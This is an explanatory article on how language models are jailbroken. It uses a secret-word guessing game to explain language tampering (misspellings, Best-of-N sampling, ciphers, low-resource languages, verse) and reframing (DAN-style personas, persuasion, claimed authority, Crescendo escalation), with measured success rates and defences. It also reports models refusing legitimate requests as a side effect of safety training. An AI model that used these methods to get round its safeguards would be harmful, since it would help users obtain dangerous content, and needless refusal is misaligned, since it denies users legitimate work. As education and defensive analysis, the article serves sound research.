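# Language Tampering and Architecture Exploitation as Ways of Jailbreaking Language Models

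## How a language model refuses, and what a jailbreak changes

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. Many developers also add checks around the deployed model. A jailbreak is an attack in which a user gets the model to produce something these safeguards are meant to block.

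Jailbreaks fall into two families. In language tampering, the attacker changes only the text of the request: its spelling, encoding, language, style or framing. In architecture exploitation, the attacker targets the model's internal computation, or the interface and filters a company uses to serve it. The difference is easiest to see by following one harmless request through a model.

### From typed text to answer

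Suppose a company builds a word-guessing game on a language model. The company tells the model that the secret word is "marzipan" and not to reveal it. A player asks for the word, and the model replies that it can't reveal it.

Software first splits all of this text into tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or part of one, from a fixed vocabulary of about 100,000. Each token has a number, and the model works on these numbers, with no direct access to letters. "Marzipan" might be three tokens. Replacing one of its a's with a 4 would produce a different sequence of tokens, though a person could still read the word easily.

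The model receives the player's question together with everything the company wrote. To mark who is speaking, a chat template wraps each message in special tokens, following a fixed pattern. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that these reserved vocabulary entries mark structure and have no meaning as language. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a popular software library for running models, lists three common roles: system, for instructions on how the model should act; user; and assistant, for the model's own messages. In the game, the rule about marzipan is in a system message and the question is in a user message. The template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, some models continue the player's message instead of answering it.

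Templates vary, even between two models built from the same base. In the experiments of *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), the template of Google's Gemma-2-9B had no system role, and the researchers attacked it without a system message. A game built on that model would have to put its rule in the same kind of message as the player's questions.

The template still produces a single sequence of tokens. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The markers make a difference only because the model was trained to respond to them, and no other mechanism keeps the company's tokens apart from the player's.

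Each token in the row then becomes a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through the model's layers, often several dozen in succession. Each layer revises every list, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens (a step called attention) and partly by transforming each list on its own. The lists at any intermediate point are called activations. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produced and that determine how each layer revises the lists. Weights stay the same from one request to the next, while activations are computed anew for each text. By the later layers, the activations at the end of the row depend on both the player's question and the company's rule.

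After the last layer the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the row and runs the computation again, until the model produces a token that marks the end of its turn. The probability of a complete answer, made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, is therefore a product:

P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

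On this account, a refusal is a likely continuation of the text. The model doesn't look up a rule to check whether marzipan is secret. After the player's question, "Sorry" is a probable opening and "Marzipan" an improbable one, and once the first few words of a refusal are in the row of tokens, the rest tends to follow. If the row already held the beginning of an answer that complies, the secret word would become a likely next token, and several attacks depend on little more than this.

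*Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether twelve models could keep a secret protected by a password. GPT-4o wrote 500 scenarios, each with a password, a piece of confidential information, and an instruction to release the information only to users who gave the password. On plain requests without the password, OpenAI's models and Gemini 2.5 Flash always withheld both the password and the information. Qwen-3 4B, a small model, withheld both in 63% of cases and revealed the password in 36%. The researchers then wrapped the same requests in a fixed jailbreak text. With this text added, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the secret 40% of the time, down from 100%, and Qwen-3 14B kept it 15% of the time, down from 94%.

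GPT-4o still leaked nothing under that attack, but it served only 38% of users who had the right password, down from 83% before. Sam and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained its models to refuse anything that arrives in a recognisable jailbreak. More generally, a model can score perfectly on resisting attacks by refusing requests it ought to grant. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

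### Where refusal comes from

The rule in the game comes from the company's instruction, and without it, nothing would stop the same model from saying "marzipan". But a model usually refuses a request for help with a weapon even when it has no instructions, because the tendency to refuse is in its weights.

A language model learns to refuse during training, and NIST describes the typical stages. Pretraining on a huge amount of raw internet text teaches the model to predict the next token. Nothing in that objective favours refusing, so a model fresh from pretraining may continue a dangerous text as readily as a harmless one. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of good answers. After that, people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning shifts the main model's weights towards answers that score well.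 Safety training applies these later stages to harmful requests, where the answer to imitate or prefer is a refusal.

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, trace the weak spots in safety training to the training data. The same stage of training rewards a model for being helpful and for being harmless, and some requests bring those two goals into conflict. Preference data also can't cover everything in the pretraining text, so the model can handle some kinds of text well enough, perhaps an unusual language or format, without having been trained to refuse in them. Even within the subjects that safety training covers, some areas have too few examples for the model to keep refusing when the wording changes slightly.

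Safety training does not reliably delete what a model learned in pretraining, and jailbreaks depend on that knowledge still being there. NIST warns that attackers can target safety training to recover the harmful capabilities that remain.

### What a provider adds, and what a download leaves behind

A company that serves a model over the internet can add safeguards to those trained into the weights. It can write a system prompt, a message at the start of the conversation that sets the model's task and limits and is usually hidden from the user. The rule about marzipan is an example. It can also run classifiers, which are separate models or probes that check requests or answers and can block them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes OpenAI's use of classifiers as an extra layer over a model that already has safety training.

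In the game, an output filter could be as simple as a program that blocks any answer containing the string "marzipan". It would miss an answer that spells the word with hyphens.

Limits on the interface are less visible. Peláez-González and colleagues most emphasize the rule that users can't write tokens into the part of the conversation reserved for the answer. NIST points out that services also differ in how much users can influence the choice of tokens and in whether the service returns the tokens' probabilities along with the text.

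Many of a product's safeguards can sit outside the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. SC Media reported that an earlier Fable model used a two-stage system, which first screened the model's internal activations for signs of misuse and then used a classifier.

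Most of these safeguards are absent when a user runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The user writes the system prompt or leaves it out, there is no classifier unless the user installs one, and the user can write any part of the conversation, including the model's turns. Hugging Face's guide documents a way to have the model continue an answer that the user has begun, a feature meant to help produce well-formatted output.

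The developer also loses control of the copy. OpenAI wrote in the model card for its gpt-oss open-weight models that determined attackers could fine-tune them to remove the refusals after release, and that the company would be unable to add protections or revoke access. Safety training is the only layer of protection included in the download, and a user can undo it by changing the weights. Businesses that build on such a model can add the outer layers back themselves. OpenAI has released an open-weight classifier that they can use for this, and they decide how, or whether, to act on its results.

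### Where each family intervenes

On the guessing game, the two families look like this:

| Stage | Language tampering | Architecture exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The player's message | Asks for the word in another language, say, or as part of a story | Can leave the question exactly as it was |
| Chat template | Leaves it alone | Puts text where players shouldn't be able to write, such as the start of the answer |
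| Layers and activations | Affects them only through the wording | Edits the weights, or alters activations while the model runs |
| Choice of the next token | Affects it only through the wording | Changes how the software picks from the probabilities |
| Filters on request and answer | Uses wording that the filter doesn't recognise | Exploits how the filter works or how the service connects it to the model |

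Language tampering and architecture exploitation differ in what the attacker manipulates directly. A distinction between "text" and "computation" can't separate them, because any prompt changes the model's activations.

Some attacks combine language tampering with architecture exploitation. A computer search that uses a model's internals can find a string of near-gibberish that, when added to a request, makes the model likely to comply. The attacker changes only the text, but when the string works, it does so because of how that model computes, not because it disguises the request or argues for it. Text that imitates the template's special tokens is similar. It is part of the user's message, but it targets the mechanism that marks who is speaking.

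### Access, and what counts as success

An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read the outputs. White-box access also includes the model's weights and internal computation. According to *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), this lets an attacker change the parameters, manipulate activations during a run, and compute gradients, which measure how small changes inside the model or its input would shift the output. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) associates black-box attacks with commercial services such as ChatGPT and white-box attacks with downloadable models such as Llama and Gemma.

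Grey-box access lies in between. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses the term to mean access to partial internal signals, such as the probabilities of individual tokens, without parameters or gradients. NIST uses it more broadly, to include, for example, an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. The narrower sense is more useful for jailbreaks. A player who sees the chance of "Marzipan" as an opening rise from one in a million to one in a thousand learns that the last attempt was on the right track, even though both attempts look like the same refusal from the text alone.

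The two families don't correspond neatly to levels of access. *Addition by Subtraction* describes AutoDAN, a white-box method that evolves prompts over successive generations, keeping those that make the target more likely to begin with an affirmative reply. It needs access to the model's internals, but it produces text. An attacker can also develop a prompt on one model and use it on another, and researchers call it transfer when this works. Sam and colleagues optimised strings of text on Llama-3 8B and tried them on other models. The strings cut the rate at which Qwen-3 4B kept the secret from 63% to 47%, but hardly changed the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user with only black-box access can also exploit an interface that allows too much.

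The usual measure of all these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", supplies the formal parts. The attacker turns a harmful prompt P into a jailbreak prompt T(P), the model M responds, and a judge, which may be a person or another model, decides whether the response fulfils the intent of P. The judge works from the original prompt, since T(P) may no longer look anything like what the attacker is after. Over N requests,

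attack success rate = (number of requests i for which Judge(M(T(Pᵢ)), Pᵢ) is true) / N

The rate of unsafe answers depends on the judge and the choice of requests, and it should be compared with a baseline. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful prompts, both plainly and in jailbreak form. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% with the plain prompts to 18.65% with the jailbreaks, so the attacks can't be credited with the whole 18.65%. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than with the plain prompts. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether those models are robust, failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. The judge may also have made errors.

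### Jailbreak and prompt injection

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, a confusion that Rababah, Wu and colleagues tried to clear up in *SoK* (2024). In a typical prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as though they came from a person entitled to give orders. The attacker is usually a third party, and the user may well be the victim. In a jailbreak, the attacker is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes.

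Suppose a player asks the model in the guessing game to summarise a web page about sweets, and a hidden line on the page tells any model that reads it to recommend one brand of almond paste. If the model recommends the brand, somebody has hijacked it, but this is a prompt injection rather than a jailbreak because no safety policy forbids recommending almond paste.

Injection can also be direct, meaning that the user's own message overrides the instructions of the company that runs the application. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, count extracting a confidential system prompt as an injection that breaks only the application's rules. By that standard, getting "marzipan" out of the model is also an injection, and the game is a stand-in for a jailbreak rather than an actual one. A disguised harmful request to a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there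 are no instructions to override. On their account, the two categories overlap, but neither contains the other.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) distinguishes direct injection from jailbreaking by what the attacker requests. In an injection, the task is permissible but conflicts with higher-priority instructions, while in a jailbreak, the attacker requests something the model should refuse in every context. A model could therefore resist every jailbreak and still leak its operator's secrets. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an injection as a jailbreak only when planted text gets a model to do something a safety policy prohibits.

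## Disguising a request through spelling, ciphers and languages

A capable language model can answer a question in plain English, Morse code or Zulu, or as a sonnet, but its safety training may have covered little beyond plain English. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this gap between pretraining and safety training "mismatched generalisation".

Researchers tried 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests of their models, and sorted the answers by hand into compliance, refusal and unclear. Asked plainly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests. When the requests and answers were in Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, it complied with 34%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% in Base64 because it couldn't handle the encoding, not because it was cautious. It couldn't follow even a harmless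 request in Base64, and 91% of its answers to the harmful ones were unclear.

So a disguise has to do two things at once, and the chance that it works is a product:

P(success) = P(model understands the request) × P(model doesn't refuse, given that it understands)

With invented numbers:

| Request | Understands | Doesn't refuse | Succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
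| Light disguise | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Heavy disguise | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The heavy disguise gets past refusal most often but succeeds less often than the light one, because the model usually can't read it. If a stronger model could read it 90% of the time and its refusals hadn't improved, success would rise from 0.09 to 0.81. If its developer had also taught it to refuse what it decodes, and it let through only 1% of such requests, success would fall to 0.009. A more capable model can read more disguised requests and may also be able to refuse more of them, but nothing guarantees that it will. Wei and colleagues expected scale alone to make such attacks more effective. They gave the example of ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. GPT-4's answers to it were unclear 62% of the time, and they thought a successor might read it well.

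### Spelling, and many spellings

The simplest disguises change a word's characters by swapping letters for similar-looking digits, dropping vowels, capitalizing letters at random or scrambling the letters within the word. Changing the spelling also changes the tokens, so the model has to infer the word from the remaining characters and the context. A safeguard that has learned to react to the usual tokens may miss the unusual ones.

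Changing a request's spelling in a single way rarely worked, even in 2023. When Wei and colleagues swapped letters for digits, GPT-4 complied with 9% of requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with none. But an attacker can use software to try many spellings. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 harmful requests and tried up to 10,000 variants of each, made with random scrambling, capitalisation and character noise, until the model gave a harmful answer. This succeeded for 89% of the requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered attempt had worked 0.6% of the time, while trying 100 variants worked for 41% of the requests.

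A request counts as successful in these rates if any of its variants worked, so they aren't comparable with the rate for a single attempt. Hughes and colleagues also counted incomplete answers as successes if they contained relevant information, but they checked the flagged answers by hand.

Some of the effect is luck, since a model samples its answers and will occasionally comply with a request that it normally refuses. But across 500 attempts, varied spellings succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating the plain text did, depending on the model. Successful variants were still unreliable, producing a harmful answer only about 20% of the time when the researchers sent them again.

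If every variant of a request has the same independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of N works is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.01, that is 63% after 100 attempts. But some requests are harder than others. Suppose half have p = 0.05 and half have p = 0.0005. The attacker succeeds on 52% of requests after 100 attempts on each, but only 70% after 1,000, because nearly all the easier requests succeed within the first 100 attempts and almost all later gains must come from the harder ones.

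Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the results of real requests, −log(attack success rate) = aN^(−b), where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants for each model. Using only the first 1,000 attempts on text, they forecast the success rate at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law and proposes a "trap model", borrowed from the physics of glasses, in which a system escapes from one state to another by getting over barriers of random height. The chance that a given variant of a request yields an unsafe answer is

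p = min(1, e^(−α − η/T))

Here α is the request's baseline barrier, which is the same for all its variants. Each variant also has its own random barrier η, which is usually low and occasionally high. T is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Five numbers then describe a model: the average and spread of the baseline barriers, the average and spread of a second quantity that governs how high each request's random barriers tend to be, and the correlation between the baseline barriers and that second quantity.

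If the two barriers are separate, temperature should affect only the random one. To test this, Biroli fitted the formula at one temperature and predicted success rates at four others. The errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a version in which temperature acted on both barriers. Training also affected the baseline, which was nearly four times as high in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B as in the pretrained-only version. The median variant succeeded against the pretrained-only version about half the time.

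In this model the exponent keeps rising as the number of attempts grows. In the measurements it went from 0.1 at two variants to above 2 between a hundred and a thousand. Using a fit to at most 100 variants, Biroli predicted the share of requests still unbroken on two Qwen models as attempts grew towards 10,000. The predictions were accurate to within a factor of about 1.2, while an earlier formula was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. Some other researchers had reported that success eventually speeds up to an exponential rate. Biroli attributes this to their small test sets. Once only the hardest of 400 requests remains unbroken, the curve for the whole set is the curve for that request.

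The trap model seems to me to better describe how success grows with the number of attempts, but that description is not a measurement of danger.

The five models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the input rather than changing the spelling, though a smaller check with character changes showed the same structure. A blind human audit of one model's answers found that only 14% of the answers flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. The curve had the same shape under both judges, but the absolute rates differed.

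The natural remedy for odd spelling is input normalisation, in which software puts the text into a standard form before a model or filter reads it. The software can convert capitals to lower case, turn look-alike digits back into letters and correct the spelling. If it turned every variant back into the same text, an attacker could only repeat the plain request, which worked far less well. Scrambled words are harder to restore with certainty. Normalisation would also affect ordinary users, because capitals and symbols carry meaning in passwords, source code and chemical formulas, and a spelling corrector can mangle names and dialect. A service can avoid most of these problems by normalising only the copy that its filter reads, though this requires extra processing and causes some false alarms.

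### Ciphers, code and pictures made of characters

A cipher or encoding replaces the whole text of a request, which removes the familiar wording that some safeguards rely on. To read the request, the model has to know the rule, or learn it from the prompt, and apply it character by character.

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, tested ciphers on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with 11 kinds of unsafe request, in English and Chinese. For English requests about crime in the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, GPT-3.5 gave no sensible answers. GPT-4 gave sensible answers 94% of the time, and 73.4% of its answers were unsafe. For the same kind of request in Morse code, GPT-3.5 again gave no sensible answers, while GPT-4's answers made sense 86% of the time and were unsafe 55.3% of the time.

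Each prompt also cast the model as a cipher expert and showed it three examples of unsafe answers, and much of the effect may have come from this combination rather than from the ciphers. When Yuan and colleagues kept the role and the examples but used ordinary English, 70.9% of GPT-4's answers were unsafe, about as many as with the best cipher. With the examples alone, the figure was 1.0%. The experiment does show that GPT-4 could read ciphers that its predecessor could not.

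Newer models differ in the same way. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them using ciphers, to multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4.5 decoded four ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 couldn't, and stronger models generally lost less answer quality. These tests measured whether a model could still answer a disguised question, the first factor in the product, and provide little evidence about refusal.

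Code can also disguise a request. A short program might store "marz" and "ipan" separately and ask about the two joined together. The model has to follow the program to recover the word, while a safeguard that searches for "marzipan" finds only fragments. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 find and split the sensitive phrases in each request. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the resulting prompts, and Claude v1.3 complied with 59%.

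Pictures made of characters are harder for a model to read. A person sees a large letter M drawn in rows of asterisks, but the model receives the rows as a single sequence and has to work out which symbols stand above which. A filter that searches for words finds only punctuation. Because they are hard to read, such pictures are probably among the heavier disguises, where failure to understand the request protects the model more than refusal does.

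The well-known versions of these tricks rarely work on 2026 models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) applied six fixed techniques to 7,826 harmful requests, for 46,956 attempts on each of two Claude models. The techniques included Base64, character ciphers and split-up words, but also role play and other framings. An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers in 80 attempts (0.17%) and Fable 5 in 17 (0.04%).

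Even if one of the six techniques had produced all 80 successes against Opus 4.8, its success rate would be only about 1%, so the pooled results are unlikely to hide a technique that works well. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because the judges saw only answers that an earlier automatic check had flagged.

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports successful attacks with less familiar ciphers through the ordinary chat interface on models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5. Such attacks had previously depended on fine-tuning the model first. These demonstrations show that an attack can work but don't measure how often an average attempt would, and the Claude models are older than the ones Franco tested. The two results are still compatible, because developers can train a model on a handful of public encodings,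 but nobody can list every cipher that a capable model could learn from a prompt.

Decoding the input before checking it runs into the same limit. Software can try decoding every message as Base64 or Morse code and check the results, but for an arbitrary cipher, the decoder needs to be about as capable as the model it protects. Wei and colleagues called this requirement "safety-capability parity". A filter that can't decode Base64, for example, can't flag a harmful request written in it. A service could refuse anything its filter can't decode, but this would also block programmers who paste encoded data into chatbots for legitimate reasons.

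Training a model against one kind of attack can also make it refuse harmless requests. In the 2023 tests, Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, but it also refused a harmless request that used the same role-play format.

### Languages with little training data

An attacker can also disguise a request by translating it, without using or explaining a cipher. This works best in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The model must have learned enough of the language to follow the request, but its refusal training, mostly in English, may not carry over.

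Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, put 520 harmful requests through Google Translate into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. People then labelled each answer as engaging with the request, refusing it or unclear. If every unclear answer counts as a failure to understand, their results give real values for the two factors:

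| Language | Understands | Doesn't refuse, given that it understands | Succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Scots Gaelic | 88% | 49% | 43% |
| Zulu | 70% | 76% | 53% |
| Hmong | 33% | 86% | 29% |
| Guarani | 34% | 47% | 16% |

The split is rough, because some unclear answers just translated the request into English, and a model can refuse a text it has only half understood. Even so, Hmong and Zulu show the trade-off. GPT-4 refused less often in Hmong than in Zulu, but the attack also succeeded less often in Hmong, because two thirds of the answers there were unclear.

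The 79% success rate usually quoted from this study is for an attacker who tries each request in all four low-resource languages and succeeds if any of them works. The highest rate for a single language was 53%.

For the largest American developers, this gap may have closed. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) describes a repeat of MultiJail, an older multilingual test, on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, with 81,900 pairs of prompts and answers in ten languages. For all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in low-resource languages was within one percentage point of the rate in high-resource ones. A small gap means that a request in Swahili is about as likely to succeed as one in English, but both could still succeed often.

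Other recent work is less reassuring. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of published studies, concludes that safety failures rise significantly in such languages, though part of its evidence is the GPT-4 result from 2023. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) ran new tests in 18 languages, which they divided into four tiers by the amount of data available. Safety dropped sharply between the second and third tiers in every model they tested. They also tried transliteration (writing a language in a different script) and code-switching (mixing languages within a text), and found that code-switching stayed effective down to the lowest tier.

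The choice of languages may explain part of the disagreement. The lowest-resource group in the MultiJail repeat was Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which all have tens of millions of speakers, and none is as scarce online as Hmong or Guarani. The repeat is good evidence that the gap has closed for three companies' models in ten languages, but weak evidence about mixed languages, unusual scripts or other developers' models.

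The direct remedy is safety training in more languages, which would also benefit ordinary users. Yong and colleagues estimate that about 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages, and these people had been using models with weaker protection than English speakers got. Refusing more requests in unfamiliar languages is a cruder remedy that would make models less useful to those same people, and it may not work. The 2026 review describes tests in 12 Indic languages in which prompts with a strict output format produced more refusals without preventing jailbreaks.

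A service could instead translate each request into English and check the translation. That adds a step to every message, and translation loses some meaning. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 sometimes misread a request for a computer "script" as a request about a play. A filter that made the same mistake would allow the request.

### Verse

A poem can hide a request in metaphor, without misspellings or foreign words. The model has to interpret the metaphors to recognise the request, so a safeguard that relies on explicit vocabulary may miss it. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) attributes this weakness to mismatched generalisation, because verse is common in pretraining text but rare in the data used to teach refusal.

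Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues tested 25 models from nine providers in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025). They wrote 20 harmful requests as poems by hand, and 62% of the answers were unsafe. Because this sample was small and skilled authors had written it for the purpose, the team also had the model DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse with one fixed set of instructions. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 8% in prose to 43% in verse.

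Results varied widely around that average. Switching from prose to verse raised the rate of unsafe answers from 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models, from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's, though Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on verse than on prose. Three judge models labelled the answers, and people checked a sample. An answer could count as unsafe for going along with a harmful request even if it contained no usable instructions.

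Within some model families, the smaller models gave fewer unsafe answers. On the 1,200 poems, the rate rose from 1.5% for GPT-5 nano to 3.7% for GPT-5 mini and 6.1% for GPT-5. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to understand the metaphor, which would be another example of the understanding factor, or may refuse anything that looks strange. The pattern doesn't hold for every family. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the much stronger 2.5 Pro had similar rates, at 65% and 67%.

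*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhyme, metre, imagery or another poetic device gets the open-weight model Qwen3-14B to answer requests it refuses in prose. The researchers took 30 pairs of poems and prose requests and removed or added one device at a time. No single device decided the outcome. Removing the rhyme turned 5 of 30 successful poems into refusals. Adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but in those seven cases the researchers had to replace an explicit word with a milder one to make the rhyme. The model refused again when they removed nearly all the devices, or when they put the explicit vocabulary back into the poems.

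Other literary styles work too. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, rewrote harmful requests in five styles, including theological debate and stream of consciousness, and tested them on 31 models. The share of unsafe answers rose from 3.84% for the plain requests to between 37% and 65%, depending on the style. Anthropic's models again had the lowest rate, at 17%, while OpenAI's had a rate of around 42%. The rewrites also gave the model a scholarly task, such as interpreting the text, so they combine disguise with competing objectives, the conflict between being helpful and being safe. We therefore can't tell from these results how much of the increase came from style alone.

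The work on Qwen3-14B suggests having a model paraphrase each request in plain prose and checking the paraphrase. The paraphrase would have to state explicitly what is only implied by the metaphors, since the safeguard might still miss the request if a faithful paraphrase kept the milder words. The paraphrasing model must be good enough to spot the hidden request, but if it reads too much into imagery, innocent poems will be flagged. As with normalisation, the paraphrase should go only to the filter, because the model needs the original text to help someone with a sonnet.

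## Reframing a request through roles, persuasion and conversation

A player of the guessing game could ask the model to play a retired confectioner who can't keep a secret. Nothing in that request is misspelt, encoded or translated. If the model answers "marzipan", it has broken the rule to stay in character, even though it understood both the question and the rule.

Wei and colleagues call this kind of failure "competing objectives". Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly and following instructions as well as for being safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which a refusal would score poorly on the first two objectives. A model can interpret a reframed request more reliably than a disguised one, so the understanding factor in the earlier product is close to 1 and the attack's success depends on whether the model refuses.

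Reframing a request therefore requires little capability from the model, so being less capable does not protect a model from it. In the 2023 tests, Base64 failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the most successful role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests to that model and 75% of requests to GPT-4.

Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective itself. Their example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Leaving out a term that rewards the prediction of pretraining text, its training looks for the model π that maximises

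average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before this stage, KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. For the ideal solution,

odds of complying = odds under π₀ × e^((reward for complying − reward for refusing)/β)

As an invented example, suppose π₀ is 10 times as likely to comply with a plain request as to refuse it, and the reward for refusing divides those odds by 1,000. The trained model then complies about once in a hundred times. If a story makes compliance 1,000 times as likely as refusal under π₀, the model trained with the same reward complies about half the time. A larger reward for refusing would lower both odds by the same factor. Real training only approximates the ideal, but the formula shows how a frame can help an attacker without hiding anything.

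Two small experiments, each with only 32 harmful requests, support the account. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the requests (seven) when the prompt told it to begin its answer with a particular enthusiastic phrase, compared with 6% when the phrase was just a greeting. It complied with 25% when the prompt included rules against the usual wording of a refusal, and with none when those rules were reversed.

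### Personas and stories

Soon after ChatGPT's release, users began to share persona prompts online. The best known, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), gave the model dense instructions for playing a character without restrictions. Wei and colleagues tested four popular prompts from a sharing site on GPT-4 and found that they worked on 0% to 75% of requests, depending on the prompt. All four are now outdated. In Franco's 2026 test of two Claude models, six fixed techniques, including role play, together succeeded in under 0.2% of attempts.

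Personas and fiction work as jailbreaks when a model treats what a character says as separate from what it tells the user. Some attacks increase this separation by nesting one story inside another. But a reader can use information just as well when a character supplies it, and the confectioner's line still gives away "marzipan". A model that considers what its answer would reveal has the same reason to refuse with or without the story. It can also continue to take part in harmless role play, which a model that has only learned to distrust role play can't do.

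### Persuasion and claimed authority

An attacker can also keep the model in its usual role and give it reasons to comply. *Guarding the Guardrails*, by Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), draws on Zeng and colleagues' 2024 catalogue of forty persuasion techniques, including appeals to evidence, expert endorsement, sympathy and urgency. Models learn from human dialogue, where such appeals often succeed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes claiming an educational or research purpose as a typical example of competing objectives.

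These appeals have worked when the stated reason, if true, would make the answer acceptable and the model had no way to check it. Models differ widely in how often they comply. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasive rewrites of a standard set of harmful requests. A judge model rated 45% of GPT-4.1's answers unsafe and 47% of DeepSeek-V3's, but only 6% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Some of Claude's resistance was general caution, since it also refused about a quarter of the harmless questions in one test of over-refusal, compared with 11% for GPT-4.1.

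Persuasion is less effective when the model checks whether the stated reason changes what it should provide. A player who says they have a train to catch may be telling the truth, but the rule about the secret word still applies.

Models give extra weight to some speakers, so a user might claim authority by posing as the developer or announcing that the model is running in a special mode. Wei and colleagues found that actual authority made a large difference for one persona prompt on GPT-4. It never worked as a user message but worked on 53% of requests as the system message, which users of a hosted product normally can't write. A shared "developer mode" prompt, sent as a user message, also worked on 53% of requests on GPT-4, but on 0% on Claude v1.3.

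A model can't verify a job title typed into a chat, and no title should matter for the most dangerous requests. Where credentials do matter, a company can check them outside the conversation so that the model doesn't have to take the user's word, as Anthropic does when organisations apply for Mythos.

### Escalation over several turns

In 2024 Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described Crescendo, an attack that opens with innocent questions and steers the conversation towards a forbidden one. In the guessing game, a player might chat about sweets, move on to almonds, and then ask the model to continue a list it has already started. Each request goes only slightly further than the last. The model's earlier answers are part of the text it is continuing, which makes it more likely to keep going in the same direction.

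The attack depends on a target model that processes the whole conversation but evaluates mainly the latest message. A filter that checks messages one at a time has the same weakness, because no single message contains the full intent. The gradual approach helps the attacker much less if the model or filter considers what the next answer would add to the earlier ones.

### What 48 students managed

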